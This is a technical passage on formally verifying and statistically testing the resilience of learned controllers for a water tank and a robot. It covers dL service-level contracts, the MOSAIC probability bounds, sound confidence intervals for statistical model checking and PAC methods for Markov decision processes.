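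F always allows the controller to close the outlet, so the level never falls below 1 m, even if every pump stops permanently. However, consumers get nothing while the outlet is closed. Resilience also requires specifying how much service remains during a failure and when full service returns.

### Four patterns for disturbances

*Reusable Specification Patterns for Verification of Resilience in Autonomous Hybrid Systems* (Adelt, Mensing and Herber, 2024) presents such statements, together with templates for proving them in KeYmaera X. It starts from Jean-Claude Laprie's informal definition of resilience as the persistence of a justifiably trusted service despite changes. Its two case studies, a water tank with a pump and a factory robot that must not collide with a moving opponent, follow models that MathWorks uses to demonstrate its software.

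The study calls a disturbance a stressor and gives a pattern for each of four kinds. The last column of the table applies each pattern to the tank at 1.5 m, with hourly decisions and an inflow of 15 m³/h. The disturbance sizes are illustrative.

| Pattern | Change to the program | Example for the tank | Permitted supply (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stressor | None | – | 35 |
| Discrete noise | Adds a bounded error to an assigned value | Level sensor reads up to 0.1 m too high | 31 |
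| Continuous noise | Adds a bounded disturbance to a rate of change | Leak of up to 5 m³/h | 30 |
| Delay | Lets the clock run past T by a bounded time | Controller decides up to 15 minutes late | 31 |
| Failure | Offers a failed behaviour next to the normal one | Pump stops | 20 |

In the study, discrete noise affects the robot's distance sensor. Continuous noise appears as a leak in the tank and as drift in the robot's motion, for example from slipping wheels. Delays affect the learning controllers in both systems.

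A stressor may add behaviour to a model but must not remove any. The possible errors must therefore include zero if the program adds them to a value, or one if it multiplies by them. Every run of the undisturbed plant is then also a run of the disturbed plant, so a safety proof for the disturbed plant applies to both.

Some combinations of failures make safety impossible to guarantee. If the pump may stay off forever while the tank leaks, no setting can keep the level at 1 m. KeYmaera X might still accept a safety proof, but only because the contract would permit the controller no action. The engineer has to limit how long the failure lasts or give up the permanent guarantee. Adelt and colleagues state their verified properties for one kind of stressor at a time.

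### Service levels with two thresholds

A contract with a single threshold allows an abrupt loss of service. At 2.6 m, F permits a supply of 64 m³/h for an hour. If the pump stops at the start of that hour, the level can fall to 1 m by the end, and the controller must then cut the supply from 64 m³/h to zero.

Adelt and colleagues avoid this with service levels. Each service level permits a range of actions. It guarantees one safety threshold under low stress and a lower one under high stress. For pump failures, stress is low when the pump works and high when it has stopped. For noise, delay and leaks, the engineer chooses one bound for low stress and a larger one for high stress.

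The resilience contract for the tank consists of two inequalities:

- Low stress: h + (i − s) · T/40 ≥ θ_low
- High stress: h − s · T/40 ≥ θ_high

The controller may use a service level only if both conditions hold, because nobody knows when it decides whether the pump will stop. The following values are again only illustrative and are for hourly decisions.

| Service level | Supply limit s (m³/h) | θ_low (m) | θ_high (m) |
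|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Degraded | 20 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The threshold for full service under high stress equals the threshold for degraded service under low stress, so a failure during full service leaves enough water for degraded service.

Suppose the level is 2.6 m at six o'clock and the pump stops just after the controller chooses full service. Consumers draw 40 m³, so the level is 1.6 m at seven. Full service would now violate the high-stress inequality, but degraded service satisfies it (1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1). At eight the level is 1.1 m, and the controller has to close the outlet. The town gets two hours of supply after the failure, the second at half the rate, and the water level never falls below 1 m. In this example the controller does not need a failure alarm, because the level alone determines which service is possible.

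The program first checks whether any action satisfies the contract for full service. If so, the learner must choose among those actions. If not, the program tries degraded service, and then no service. This removes a weakness of the basic threshold contract, under which a controller could keep the outlet closed for ever and still be safe. The learner can still optimise within a service level. At 4 m, for instance, it could give full service for an hour with the pump off, since the level would fall only to 3 m.

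More service levels would allow a more gradual decline but would require writing and proving more contracts. Adelt and colleagues leave the number of levels to the designer and plan to develop guidelines for choosing it.

### Why the tank recovers and the robot may not

The double threshold governs how service declines but does not require it to resume. After the repair, a controller could leave the tank at 1.1 m, pump nothing and provide no service, since no higher service level would be possible.

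Adelt and colleagues therefore add a recovery pattern. While service is reduced, the controller must choose settings that would raise the level by at least a recovery rate rr in each period under low stress:

(i − s) · T/40 ≥ rr.

A recovery rate of 0.2 m per hour requires the pump to deliver at least 8 m³/h more than the supply limit. If the pump restarts at the moment of a decision, with the level at 1 m, the tank reaches 1.6 m after three hours and can give degraded service. After eight hours it reaches 2.6 m and can give full service. These are the longest possible times, since recovery is faster if consumers draw less than the limit or the pump delivers more.

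The proof works because consumers can draw at most s and the controller chooses both s and i, so consumers cannot stop the level from recovering.

The robot has no such control over its surroundings. It has two service levels, moving and stopped. While moving, it must keep an evasion distance that leaves its opponent room to avoid it when stress is low, and at least a shorter stopping distance when stress is high. If it can guarantee neither, it stops. The opponent may then stay next to it forever, even when all sensors and motors work perfectly, and the robot cannot make it leave by changing its own speed. One could prove recovery by assuming that opponents always move away within, say, a minute, but the guarantee would then depend on the opponents' behaviour.

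Adelt and colleagues prove a weaker property for the robot. If a severe delay ends while the opponent is farther away than the evasion distance, the robot again keeps that distance or stops. The stronger safety guarantee therefore holds again, although the robot may never get to move.

### Recording when a failure began and ended

A statement such as "full service returns within eight hours of the repair" refers to the past, but the safety claims used so far describe only the current state. The program therefore has to store the relevant history. Adelt and colleagues do this with observers, which are extra variables that record events without influencing the plant or the controller.

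For the pump, the observer can look like this in simplified form:

```
f_old := f;
( {q := i;  f := 0}  ∪  {q := 0;  f := 1} );
if (f_old = 0 ∧ f = 1) { t_fail := t;  h_fail := h;  s_fail := s }
if (f_old = 1 ∧ f = 0) { t_repair := t }
```

Here f is 1 while the pump is out of order, and t is the time since the start. When a failure begins, the observer stores the time, the water level and the current supply. When the failure ends, it stores the time of the repair as t_repair. Recovery can then be expressed as the claim that the service level is full whenever f = 0 and t − t_repair is at least a given length.

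The patterns for noise and delay compare the disturbance's current size with its previous size. For a delayed robot controller, the observer records the time and distance when the delay goes from low to high stress and again when it returns to low.

### The verified properties and the work behind them

Adelt and colleagues proved four properties of the water system with pump failures:

- If the system was giving full service when the pump failed, and the failure has lasted less than a set time, it still gives degraded service.
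- Once the pump has worked for a set time, the system gives at least degraded service.
- Once the pump has worked for a set time, the system gives full service. (The second and third properties have separate time limits.)
- The water never falls below the minimum level, even when this means that nobody receives any.

The guarantees hold for any sequence of failures and repairs, over unlimited time, and for any learner that keeps to the contract. They still hold if a pump fails every afternoon, but the pump may never work long enough for the guarantee of full service to apply.

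For the robot, there are six properties, three with delay, two with sensor noise and one with drift. All ten proofs are publicly available.

The two recovery properties of the water system were the hardest to prove. The proof for degraded service took 169 manual steps and about two person-days, and the proof for full service took 259 steps and about three person-days. Each of the other eight proofs took less than one person-day. The recovery proofs were presumably harder because their invariants must relate the time since the repair to the rise in the water level, whereas an invariant for a minimum level doesn't have to track earlier events. Adelt and colleagues warn that the number of steps is only a rough measure, since a clever invariant can shorten a proof.

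A few days of work is little for a controller that will run a water supply for years, but these figures come from the people who designed the patterns, and both systems are small. The study does not compare these proofs with proofs done without the patterns, so it does not measure how much work the patterns save. It also does not test a trained controller, so it does not show how well one would run the pumps under these contracts.

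Writing the contracts takes expertise as well. *Defining Contracts for Autonomous Hybrid Systems in Structured Natural Language* (Adelt, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends FRET, a requirements tool, with templates for such contracts. An engineer fills in a restricted form of English, and FRET helps derive the dL formula from it. This should make the formulas easier to write, but someone still has to choose the thresholds and carry out the proof.

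### Bounding the probability of a failure

A water company cannot use any of these proofs to work out how many hours a year it will give degraded service. Some safety standards require numbers of this kind, because they define safety integrity levels, which set acceptable probabilities or rates of dangerous failure. Engineers can calculate such figures by probabilistic model checking, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) describe in *Probabilistic Model Checking*. This method takes a model with probabilities, such as a Markov decision process, and computes the probability of a stated event from the whole model, without simulating sample runs. Engineers have used it on systems such as airbags, pacemakers and satellites.

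Calculating how safe a neural-network controller is can be difficult, because the system it controls has infinitely many states and nobody can read the controller's rule directly from its weights. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) addresses both problems with an algorithm called MOSAIC (unrelated to the Mosaic method for proving networks safe). The algorithm computes an upper limit on the probability that a trained controller with faulty actuators reaches an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

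The user supplies the network, a deterministic model of the plant and a fault model. For each action the controller may choose, the fault model lists what the plant may actually do and the probability of each outcome. For example, an action can fail to happen or happen twice.

MOSAIC then proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the possible starting states into boxes, each of which gives a range for every variable.
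2. For each box, it calculates bounds on the network's output. If the bounds show that the network chooses the same action everywhere in the box, the box is finished. Otherwise MOSAIC cuts it in half and tries again, down to a set precision.
3. For each possible result of the action, faulty or not, it calculates a new box that contains every state the plant could reach.
4. It repeats this up to the chosen number of steps. The boxes become the states of a finite Markov decision process. Faults have probabilities in this model, while the position within a box is nondeterministic.
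5. The model checker PRISM computes the highest probability of reaching a box that contains an unsafe state.
6. If the result is too high for some starting boxes, MOSAIC splits them and repeats the calculation.

Replacing exact states with boxes that enclose them is an example of abstract interpretation, and it gives cautious estimates of risk. Suppose a tank has a level between 1.4 and 1.6 m, a constant demand of 100 m³/h and a controller that runs one pump, which fails to run in a given 12-minute step with probability 0.2. If the pump fails, the level drops by 0.5 m, to between 0.9 and 1.1 m. Part of this box is below 1 m, so MOSAIC would count all of it as unsafe and give a failure probability of up to 0.2 for that step. If it splits the starting box at 1.5 m, the bound falls to 0 for the upper half and stays at 0.2 for the lower half.

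#### Results for two simulated machines

Bacci and Parker tested the algorithm on two standard control problems. In one, a controller pushes a pendulum left or right to keep it upright, and in the other, it moves a cart to balance a pole. They trained networks with three layers of 64 units for 6,000 episodes each. Every action was "sticky", meaning it happened twice in a row with probability 0.2.

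| | Pendulum | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Longest horizon (steps) | 7 | 7 |
| States in the finite model | up to about 160,000, then 225,000 after 50 refinements | up to about 75,000 |
| Computing time (minutes) | about 50 | about 30 |

The bound was zero for part of the pendulum's starting region, so no combination of faults could make the controller fail within seven steps from there. The refinements enlarged this safe part. For the cart and pole, the bound was close to zero in large parts of the starting region.

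Seven steps is a very short horizon. With a decision every 12 minutes, it would cover 84 minutes of a tank's operation, less than half of the morning peak from six to nine. The number of boxes grows quickly with each step, which limits the horizon. But MOSAIC examines the actual network and, unlike the dL proofs, needs no hand-made invariant.

The fault model would also need adapting for a water network. When an action fails, the basic version leaves the plant's state unchanged for that step, but consumers keep drawing water when a pump stops. The format allows an engineer to specify instead that "three pumps" sometimes results in "no pumps". A lasting breakdown is harder to represent, because MOSAIC samples faults independently at each step. If the probability of a fault is 0.2 per step, seven faults in a row occur about once in 78,000 attempts, but a broken pump can easily stay broken that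 long. The model would need an extra variable to record whether the pump is broken.

### Later methods

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the approach to controllers that choose actions at random, with probabilities set by the network. States in the same box can then have different action probabilities, so each transition in the finite model has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The experiments contain no actuator faults, though the same fault models could be added. The table shows the lowest bound for each problem. The horizons are typically the longest the method could handle within three hours.

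| Problem | Steps | Lowest bound on failure probability | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small starting region | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Bouncing ball, large starting region | 20 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 69 |

For the ball with the large starting region, one run that used rectangles as the enclosing sets gave a bound of 0.63, while octagons with otherwise the same settings gave a bound of 0. The controller was therefore safe for all 20 steps, and the whole 0.63 came from the approximation. A low bound from this method guarantees that the danger is low, but a high one may greatly overstate it.

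The delay pattern in dL requires the engineer to specify a longest delay, but computing and communication delays often have no clear upper limit because a few rare responses arrive very late. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) adds a conventional backup controller to the learned one. If no observation arrives within a time t, a switch hands control to the backup. If t is small, the switch does this often and performance suffers, while a large t leaves the vehicle or plant without a decision for longer. Su and colleagues describe the switch as a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, and convert it to a Markov decision process. Their tool searches for switching rules that meet all hard requirements, such as safety, and do as well as possible on softer ones, such as comfort or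 energy use. This resembles the use of service levels, except that the fallback is another controller and the delays have probabilities.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) removes the fixed horizon and studies properties of random systems over unlimited time. For a tank with random failures and repairs, such a property might be that full service always returns eventually, with probability one. One can prove this by finding a supermartingale certificate, a function W of the state that is never negative and falls on average by at least a fixed amount in every step without full service. Since W cannot fall below zero, the interruption must end with probability one.

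Finding W is usually hard. Abate and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can supply it, because the expected return V that a learner estimates has almost the right form. In the tank example, let the reward be 1 whenever full service is available and 0 otherwise. With discount factor γ, the function

W = 1/(1 − γ) − V

is a certificate, provided that the policy does restore full service with probability one and that the expected waiting time has a common upper limit. A trained network only approximates V, so one would still have to check that the resulting W satisfies the conditions. The experiments avoid this difficulty by calculating V exactly, on small grid worlds with finitely many states and without component faults. A valid certificate also limits the average length of an interruption, which a water company would want to know. The expected number of steps is at most the value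 of W when the interruption begins, divided by the fixed amount that W must lose on average in each step.

The University of Münster project *A Systematic Approach for Provably correct Hybrid systems* aims to combine the two kinds of result. It runs from 2026 to 2029 and is funded by the German research foundation DFG. According to its description, deductive proofs often ignore real uncertainties or rely on overly conservative assumptions, while quantitative methods cover only certain classes of systems and limited periods. The researchers plan to break a requirement for a whole plant into service levels and verify quantitative properties for each. For the tank, this might provide an estimate of how many hours a year the town goes without full service, in addition to the proof that full service returns within eight hours of a repair.

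## Estimating probabilities from simulated runs

Statistical model checking (SMC) can estimate how many days a year a town goes without full water service, but it needs a probability for every uncertain event. In a suitable model of the tank, the pump fails after a random time, its repair takes a random time, and demand varies randomly around its daily profile.

The engineer chooses a property that every simulated run either has or lacks, such as "the town has full service from midnight to midnight". The time limit lets the simulator stop at midnight with a definite answer. Without a time limit, as in "full service always returns eventually", the simulator can't decide whether the property holds if the pump is still out of order when the run ends.

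The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error ε and a confidence 1 − δ, and calculate the number of runs n.
2. Simulate n runs with fresh random numbers for each, so that no run influences another.
3. Record a 1 for every run that has the property and a 0 for every run that lacks it.
4. Report the share of ones, p̂, with the interval from p̂ − ε to p̂ + ε.

To generate a run of the timed models in *Stochastic Semantics and Statistical Model Checking for Networks of Priced Timed Automata* (2011), the simulator draws a random delay for each component, and the component with the shortest delay acts. The simulator repeats this until the run reaches its limit.

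The confidence level describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If many engineers estimated the same probability at 95% confidence, each from their own runs, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. An engineer with only one interval cannot tell from it whether it contains the true value.

### The number of runs

Let p be the true probability. In 1959 Okamoto proved that the estimate exceeds p by ε or more with a probability of at most e^(−2nε²). The same limit holds for an estimate that is too low by ε or more. The chance of an error in either direction is therefore at most 2e^(−2nε²), and this must not exceed δ:

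2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ, which is the same as n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.689. Dividing by 2 · 0.01² gives 18,445 runs.

| Error ε | Runs at 95% confidence | Runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 265 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 |

Making an estimate ten times more precise requires a hundred times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only 44% more. The formula does not include the size of the plant, so a network of fifty tanks needs as many runs as a single tank, although each run takes longer.

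### Intervals that keep their stated confidence

Okamoto's formula is safe, but its intervals are often wider than necessary because it has to work for every p. Many tools use shorter intervals. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) examined which of these contain the true value as often as they should in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*. They call a method sound if its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value over many repetitions, reaches the stated confidence for every possible p, not just on average over all p.

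The Wald interval, found in most textbooks, treats p̂ as normally distributed. It fails badly for rare events. Suppose 1% of days bring an interruption and an engineer simulates 50 days. There is about a 61% chance that none of those days has an interruption, in which case the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0 and excludes the true value of 1%.

The Wilson interval also relies on the normal distribution. It behaves better near 0 and 1 but is still unsound. Suppose 1,000 runs are simulated and each has a 0.017% chance of failing. A single failure already puts the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval just above 0.017%, so the interval contains the true probability only if no run fails. The chance of that is 84%, below the stated 95%.

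The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each number of failures, instead of the normal distribution. At 95% confidence, its lower end is the value of p at which at least the observed number of failures would occur 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the value at which at most the observed number would occur 2.5% of the time. This interval is sound for every p.

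The following table shows the 95% intervals after 3 failures in 1,000 runs.

| Method | Interval for the failure probability | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.04% to 0.64% | No |
| Wilson | 0.10% to 0.88% | No |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.06% to 0.87% | Yes |
| Okamoto | 0% to 4.6% | Yes |

Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, it requires at most 9,701 runs, about half the 18,445 required by the Okamoto bound. It requires the most runs when the estimated probability p̂ is 0.5. The same number of runs gives a much narrower interval when p̂ is near 0 or 1.

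#### Stopping early

An engineer could save runs by checking the interval after each one and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough. However, an interval that is sound for a fixed number of runs becomes unsound under this rule, because the procedure tends to stop when chance has made the results look unusually clear. The effect is extreme with the Wald interval, which has zero width if the first few runs all succeed. The procedure would then stop with an estimate of exactly 1 unless the engineer had set a minimum number of runs.

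One sound way to save runs is to use part of δ for a rough first estimate, then calculate from that estimate how many more runs are needed.

If the engineer only wants to know whether p lies above or below a limit, the sequential probability ratio test is efficient. Suppose the limit on the failure probability is 1%, and either answer is acceptable if p is between 0.5% and 1.5%. After every run, the test compares how likely the results so far would be if p were 0.5% and if it were 1.5%. It stops once they are 20 times as likely under one value as under the other. If no run fails, it accepts the system after 297 runs, and each failure postpones acceptance by about 109 runs. Even with a check after every run, the probability that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 20 in favour of the wrong value is at most 1 in 20.

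Many tools did not account for these differences. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven tools. Of the eight that let the user fix the number of runs, five used a sound method for this, and three of those used Okamoto's. Of the ten that let the user fix the error instead, only two used a sound method, both with Okamoto's formula. UPPAAL SMC used Clopper-Pearson in both settings, but its method was unsound when the user fixed the error because it checked the interval after every run. Budde and colleagues added sound methods to their own tool, modes, and made them the default.

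The choice of interval matters most for rare failures, whose probabilities a safety engineer is likely to need. It hardly matters when an event has a probability near one half and there are thousands of runs.

### Rare events

Suppose a water company must show that the tank runs dry on fewer than one day in a million. If the probability were exactly one in a million, n simulated days would all be free of violations with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. To rule this out at 95% confidence, the engineer needs

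(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995,731.

About three million runs without a single violation are therefore needed. Okamoto's formula with ε = 10⁻⁶ would require 1.8 trillion. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a violation show at 95% confidence that the probability of a violation is below 3/n. If all 30 test runs of the MathWorks controller had stayed within the limits, they would only have shown that it violates them in fewer than about one run in ten.

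Importance splitting reduces the number of runs by breaking a rare event into stages that are less rare. For a tank with three pumps, the stages could be that one pump is out of order, that two are, and that the tank is dry. Suppose each stage follows from the previous one with a probability of 1%. Of 10,000 runs from the normal state, about 100 reach the first stage. The simulator saves their states and starts 10,000 new runs from them. About 100 of these reach the second stage, and the simulator repeats the process once more. Multiplying the three shares gives an estimate near

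0.01 · 0.01 · 0.01 = 10⁻⁶.

If the chance of reaching the next stage is the same from every saved state, this estimate's standard error is about 17% of its value. Plain simulation would need about 34 million runs for the same accuracy, instead of the 30,000 used here.

The method depends on a good importance function, which ranks states by how close they are to the rare event. If the engineer ranked states by water level alone, most of the computation would go to ordinary low levels after the morning peak, from which the tank recovers. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), on stochastic models, lists work by Anne Remke's group that uses symbolic importance functions for hybrid systems. Runs from the same saved state also share a history and so are not independent, which means one cannot simply apply the Clopper-Pearson formula to the final product.

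### Average costs

The energy bill is an average, so counting ones and zeros is not enough. If the cost of every run lies between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality extends Okamoto's formula to

n ≥ (b − a)² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

In the MathWorks tank, the controller makes 120 decisions a day, each running up to three pumps, so daily pump use lies between 0 and 360 pump-steps. With 95% confidence, the average over 18,445 runs is within 3.6 pump-steps of the true average.

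Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality when the number of runs is fixed. It limits the error in the estimated share of runs below each possible cost, for all costs at once. With 18,445 runs, that error is at most one percentage point. Moving the lowest-cost 1% of runs to the maximum cost then gives a pessimistic average, and moving the highest-cost 1% to the minimum gives an optimistic one. If every simulated day cost 130 pump-steps, the true average would lie between 128.7 and 132.3, while Hoeffding's interval would be 126.4 to 133.6. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and is at best half as wide, as in this example.

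Without an upper limit on the cost, no method can guarantee an interval for the average, because an unsampled outcome may have a high enough cost to dominate it. Budde and colleagues tried the textbook normal interval on a small model in which the average depends on an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With 500 runs, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average only 39% of the time. A guaranteed lower limit on the average is still possible because costs cannot be negative.

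An average can also hide a few very bad days. The same five researchers deal with quantiles and conditional value at risk in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025). For a water company, the conditional value at risk could be the average length of interruptions on the worst 1% of days.

### Failures, noise and ageing in Simulink models

All these methods need a model with realistic random behaviour, whereas many Simulink diagrams describe a plant whose parts never fail. Blohm, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty*, provide ready-made blocks that engineers can add to a diagram:

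| Block | Effect |
|---|---|
| Timer | Counts down from a random starting time |
| Switching | Alternates between two signals after random times |
| Sampling | Reads a signal at random times and holds the last value |
| Noise | Adds a normally distributed error at regular intervals |
| Discrete ageing | Weakens a signal in steps until it needs a repair |
| Continuous ageing | Weakens a signal steadily until it needs a repair |

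A model can represent breakdowns by switching a pump's flow between its normal rate and zero. It can represent wear by reducing the flow in steps. For example, a pump with four levels that starts at 164 m³/h and loses 5% of its original flow at each ageing step delivers 164, 155.8, 147.6 and 139.4 m³/h before a repair of random length restores it. A breakdown lasts until the repair ends, unlike the sticky actions in the previous section. The timers offer only a uniform distribution and a folded normal distribution, which is the distribution of a normal variable's absolute value, and real failure records may fit neither.

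A translator turns the diagram into a stochastic hybrid automaton, which is a set of modes, such as "pump working" and "pump under repair", each with its own differential equations. Random clocks determine when the system changes mode, and a change can also set a variable to a random value. The translator converts each block separately and then joins the results along the signal lines. Simulating the automaton with the tool `modes` is much faster than simulating the diagram, and other analysis tools can use the automaton too.

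Blohm and colleagues tested the translation on two small systems. One is a heating controller that aims for 21 degrees and switches at 20.5 and 21.5 degrees, but its sensor takes readings only every 10 to 20 time units. The other measures the energy use of two devices that switch at random between high and low load. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for the probability of each event within 100 time units.

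| Event | Simulink, 5,000 runs | modes, 9,704 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature falls to 20.4 degrees | 0.726–0.751 | 0.732–0.750 |
| Temperature falls to 20.2 degrees | 0.445–0.473 | 0.446–0.466 |
| Temperature falls to 20 degrees | 0.065–0.080 | 0.050–0.059 |
| Both loads are high for 10 time units in total | 0.893–0.910 | 0.898–0.909 |
| Energy use reaches 13,000 | 0.890–0.906 | 0.891–0.904 |
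| Energy use reaches 16,000 | 0.005–0.010 | 0.004–0.007 |

An analysis took 0.3 seconds on average in modes, compared with 1,802 seconds in Simulink for the heating controller and 736 for the energy unit. At the heating controller's speeds, the three million runs needed for a one-in-a-million event would take about a minute and a half in modes and 12.5 days in Simulink.

For 20 degrees, the heating interval from modes does not overlap the one from Simulink, although Blohm and colleagues state that the intervals from modes lie inside those from Simulink. The two estimates differ by more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

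One can work out this probability by hand from the published automaton. The temperature starts at 21 degrees and falls by 0.03 degrees per time unit, so it passes 20.5 after 16.7 time units and would reach 20 after 33.3. It reaches 20 only if the sensor takes no reading between those times, because the first such reading starts the heating. The gaps between readings are uniformly distributed from 10 to 20 time units, so the probability of this is 1/18, or 5.6%. A second fall to 20 cannot happen before time 100. The interval from modes contains 5.6% and the one from Simulink does not. Each interval, however narrow, describes only the model that produced its runs, and the Simulink model may start differently, or its fixed time steps of 0.05 may affect the switching.

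### Choices without probabilities

A simulator can only continue a run if the model determines the next step or gives probabilities for it. If the controller may run any number of pumps from 0 to 3, and the model gives no probabilities for that choice, the probability of full service depends on the policy used to make it. The engineer usually wants the highest probability over all policies, to know what a good controller could achieve. If the environment makes the choices, the lowest is more relevant.

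Some tools choose uniformly at random in such cases, which can give a very misleading answer. With each pump setting equally likely, the inflow averages 197 m³/h, while demand just after midnight is 28 m³/h, so a half-full tank would overflow within about an hour on average. The tool would report that overflow is almost certain, even though a sensible controller avoids it easily.

An alternative is to try many policies. In lightweight strategy sampling, a single integer stands for a policy, and a fixed formula turns the integer and the current state into a choice. The simulator can therefore test thousands of policies with very little memory. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to several objectives at once. Sampling works well only if good policies are common. For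 the tank they are rare, because most randomly drawn policies run the pumps at night about as often as in the morning.

Picking the best of many policies also distorts the estimate, since the policy that scores best probably had lucky runs. If an engineer wants 95% confidence that the estimates for 100 policies are all within 0.01 of the true values, each estimate gets a δ of 0.0005 and needs 41,471 runs under Okamoto's formula. Choosing a policy from rough estimates and then testing it on 18,445 fresh runs takes far fewer runs in total.

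### Learning a policy and then testing it

*Learning optimal decisions for stochastic hybrid systems* (Niehage, Hartmanns and Remke, 2021) replaces the random search with reinforcement learning. Q-learning first tries to find a policy that maximises or minimises the probability of a given property. SMC then estimates that probability under the learned policy.

The table of values Q(z, a) that Q-learning keeps, for state z and action a, must be finite. For the tank, it could divide the level into 14 bands of 0.5 m, the day into 24 hours and the pump's condition into working or failed. This gives 672 cells with four actions each. The reward is 1 at the end of a run with full service throughout and 0 otherwise. After each step from cell z to cell z′, the learner updates

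Q(z, a) ← Q(z, a) + α · (r + max Q(z′, b) − Q(z, a)),

where r is the reward, the maximum is over all actions b, and α sets how strongly one new experience changes the table. At the end of a run there is no next cell, and the maximum counts as zero. The values gradually approach the probability of full service if the controller takes action a and then acts as well as it can.

Only the learner uses these cells. The simulator still calculates the exact level, so 3.01 m and 3.49 m share a table entry but develop differently in simulation. Coarse cells may produce a worse policy, but they do not make the final estimate less reliable, because in the second phase the policy is fixed and controls the continuous model directly. The estimate needs new runs because the training runs came from many different policies.

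Niehage and colleagues built the method into HYPEG, a tool for Petri nets that combine continuous flows with random events, and modes, a tool for hybrid automata. The method accepts linear and nonlinear dynamics. They tested it in two case studies and, for a linear model, compared it with existing analytical techniques. The learner quickly found near-optimal policies for both maximising and minimising the probability. The linear comparison makes it possible to measure how close a learned policy is to the analytical optimum, which is often unavailable for nonlinear plants.

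They learned both prophetic and non-prophetic policies. A prophetic policy uses information about when future random events will happen. For example, a simulator often draws the time of the next pump failure in advance, and a learner with access to that time will fill the tank just before the failure. A real controller can't do this, so the stored times must be hidden from the learner to get a usable controller. A prophetic optimum is still useful as an upper limit on what any realistic controller can achieve. Pilch, Hartmanns and Remke (2020), in *Classic and Non-Prophetic Model Checking*, give algorithms that compute both kinds of optimum for hybrid Petri nets. Their non-prophetic algorithm works for all such nets, while the prophetic one requires the model to encode the times of random events.

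#### A bound from one side

Suppose SMC estimates that a learned policy gives full service on 97% of days, with an error of one percentage point. The best possible policy must do at least as well, so it gives full service on at least 96% of days, at the stated confidence. It could reach 99.9%, because the learner may have missed a much better policy. More test runs of the learned policy would narrow its interval but would not show how well other policies perform.

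The limitation is minor for a company that intends to install this policy, since the estimate describes the controller it will use. It is more serious when the environment determines the choices. If a learner searches for the most harmful pattern of demand and finds one that empties the tank on 2% of days, the worst case is at least that bad and may be worse. Even if the learner finds no harmful pattern, one may still exist.

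### Bounds from both sides

An upper limit on the highest achievable probability requires evidence about the actions that the learned policy avoids. For example, the company can repair a worn pump now or later. In 100 simulations of each option, early repair preserves full service 90 times and late repair 80 times. The 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals are 0.82 to 0.95 and 0.71 to 0.87. With at least 90% confidence, both intervals are correct, so the better option preserves full service with a probability between 0.82 and 0.95. Without the data on late repair, the upper limit would be 1, because late repair might always preserve full service.

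PAC ("probably approximately correct") methods extend this reasoning to long sequences of decisions. They repeat three steps:

1. Simulate the Markov decision process and count how often each action leads to each next state.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for every transition probability.
3. Calculate the lowest and highest value of the optimum that these intervals allow, and stop if the two are close enough.

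The third step starts with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1 for every state whose outcome is still open, then tightens both by working backwards from the goal. States in which a policy can circulate forever need special treatment, since otherwise each could keep an upper limit of 1 only because the others do, even if the policy never reaches the goal.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presented the first practical algorithm of this kind for properties without a time limit. An earlier algorithm would have needed longer than the age of the universe for some systems with only 12 states, whereas the 2019 algorithm often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. It requires a lower bound on the smallest non-zero transition probability. Without one, there could always be a transition too rare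 to have appeared in any run so far, and even such a transition can decide the outcome over unlimited time.

Repeating the three steps raises the same problem as checking an interval after every run. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found that most published methods use the full δ again in every round, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. The one exception they name, apparently the algorithm by Ashok and colleagues, divides δ among the rounds. This is correct but requires more runs. If each round gets half the δ of the one before, the tenth round needs nearly three times as many runs as a single test under Okamoto's formula.

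Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences instead. These intervals are designed to be correct at every point in an unlimited series of samples, so the algorithm can check them any number of times. On average, their tool needed 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

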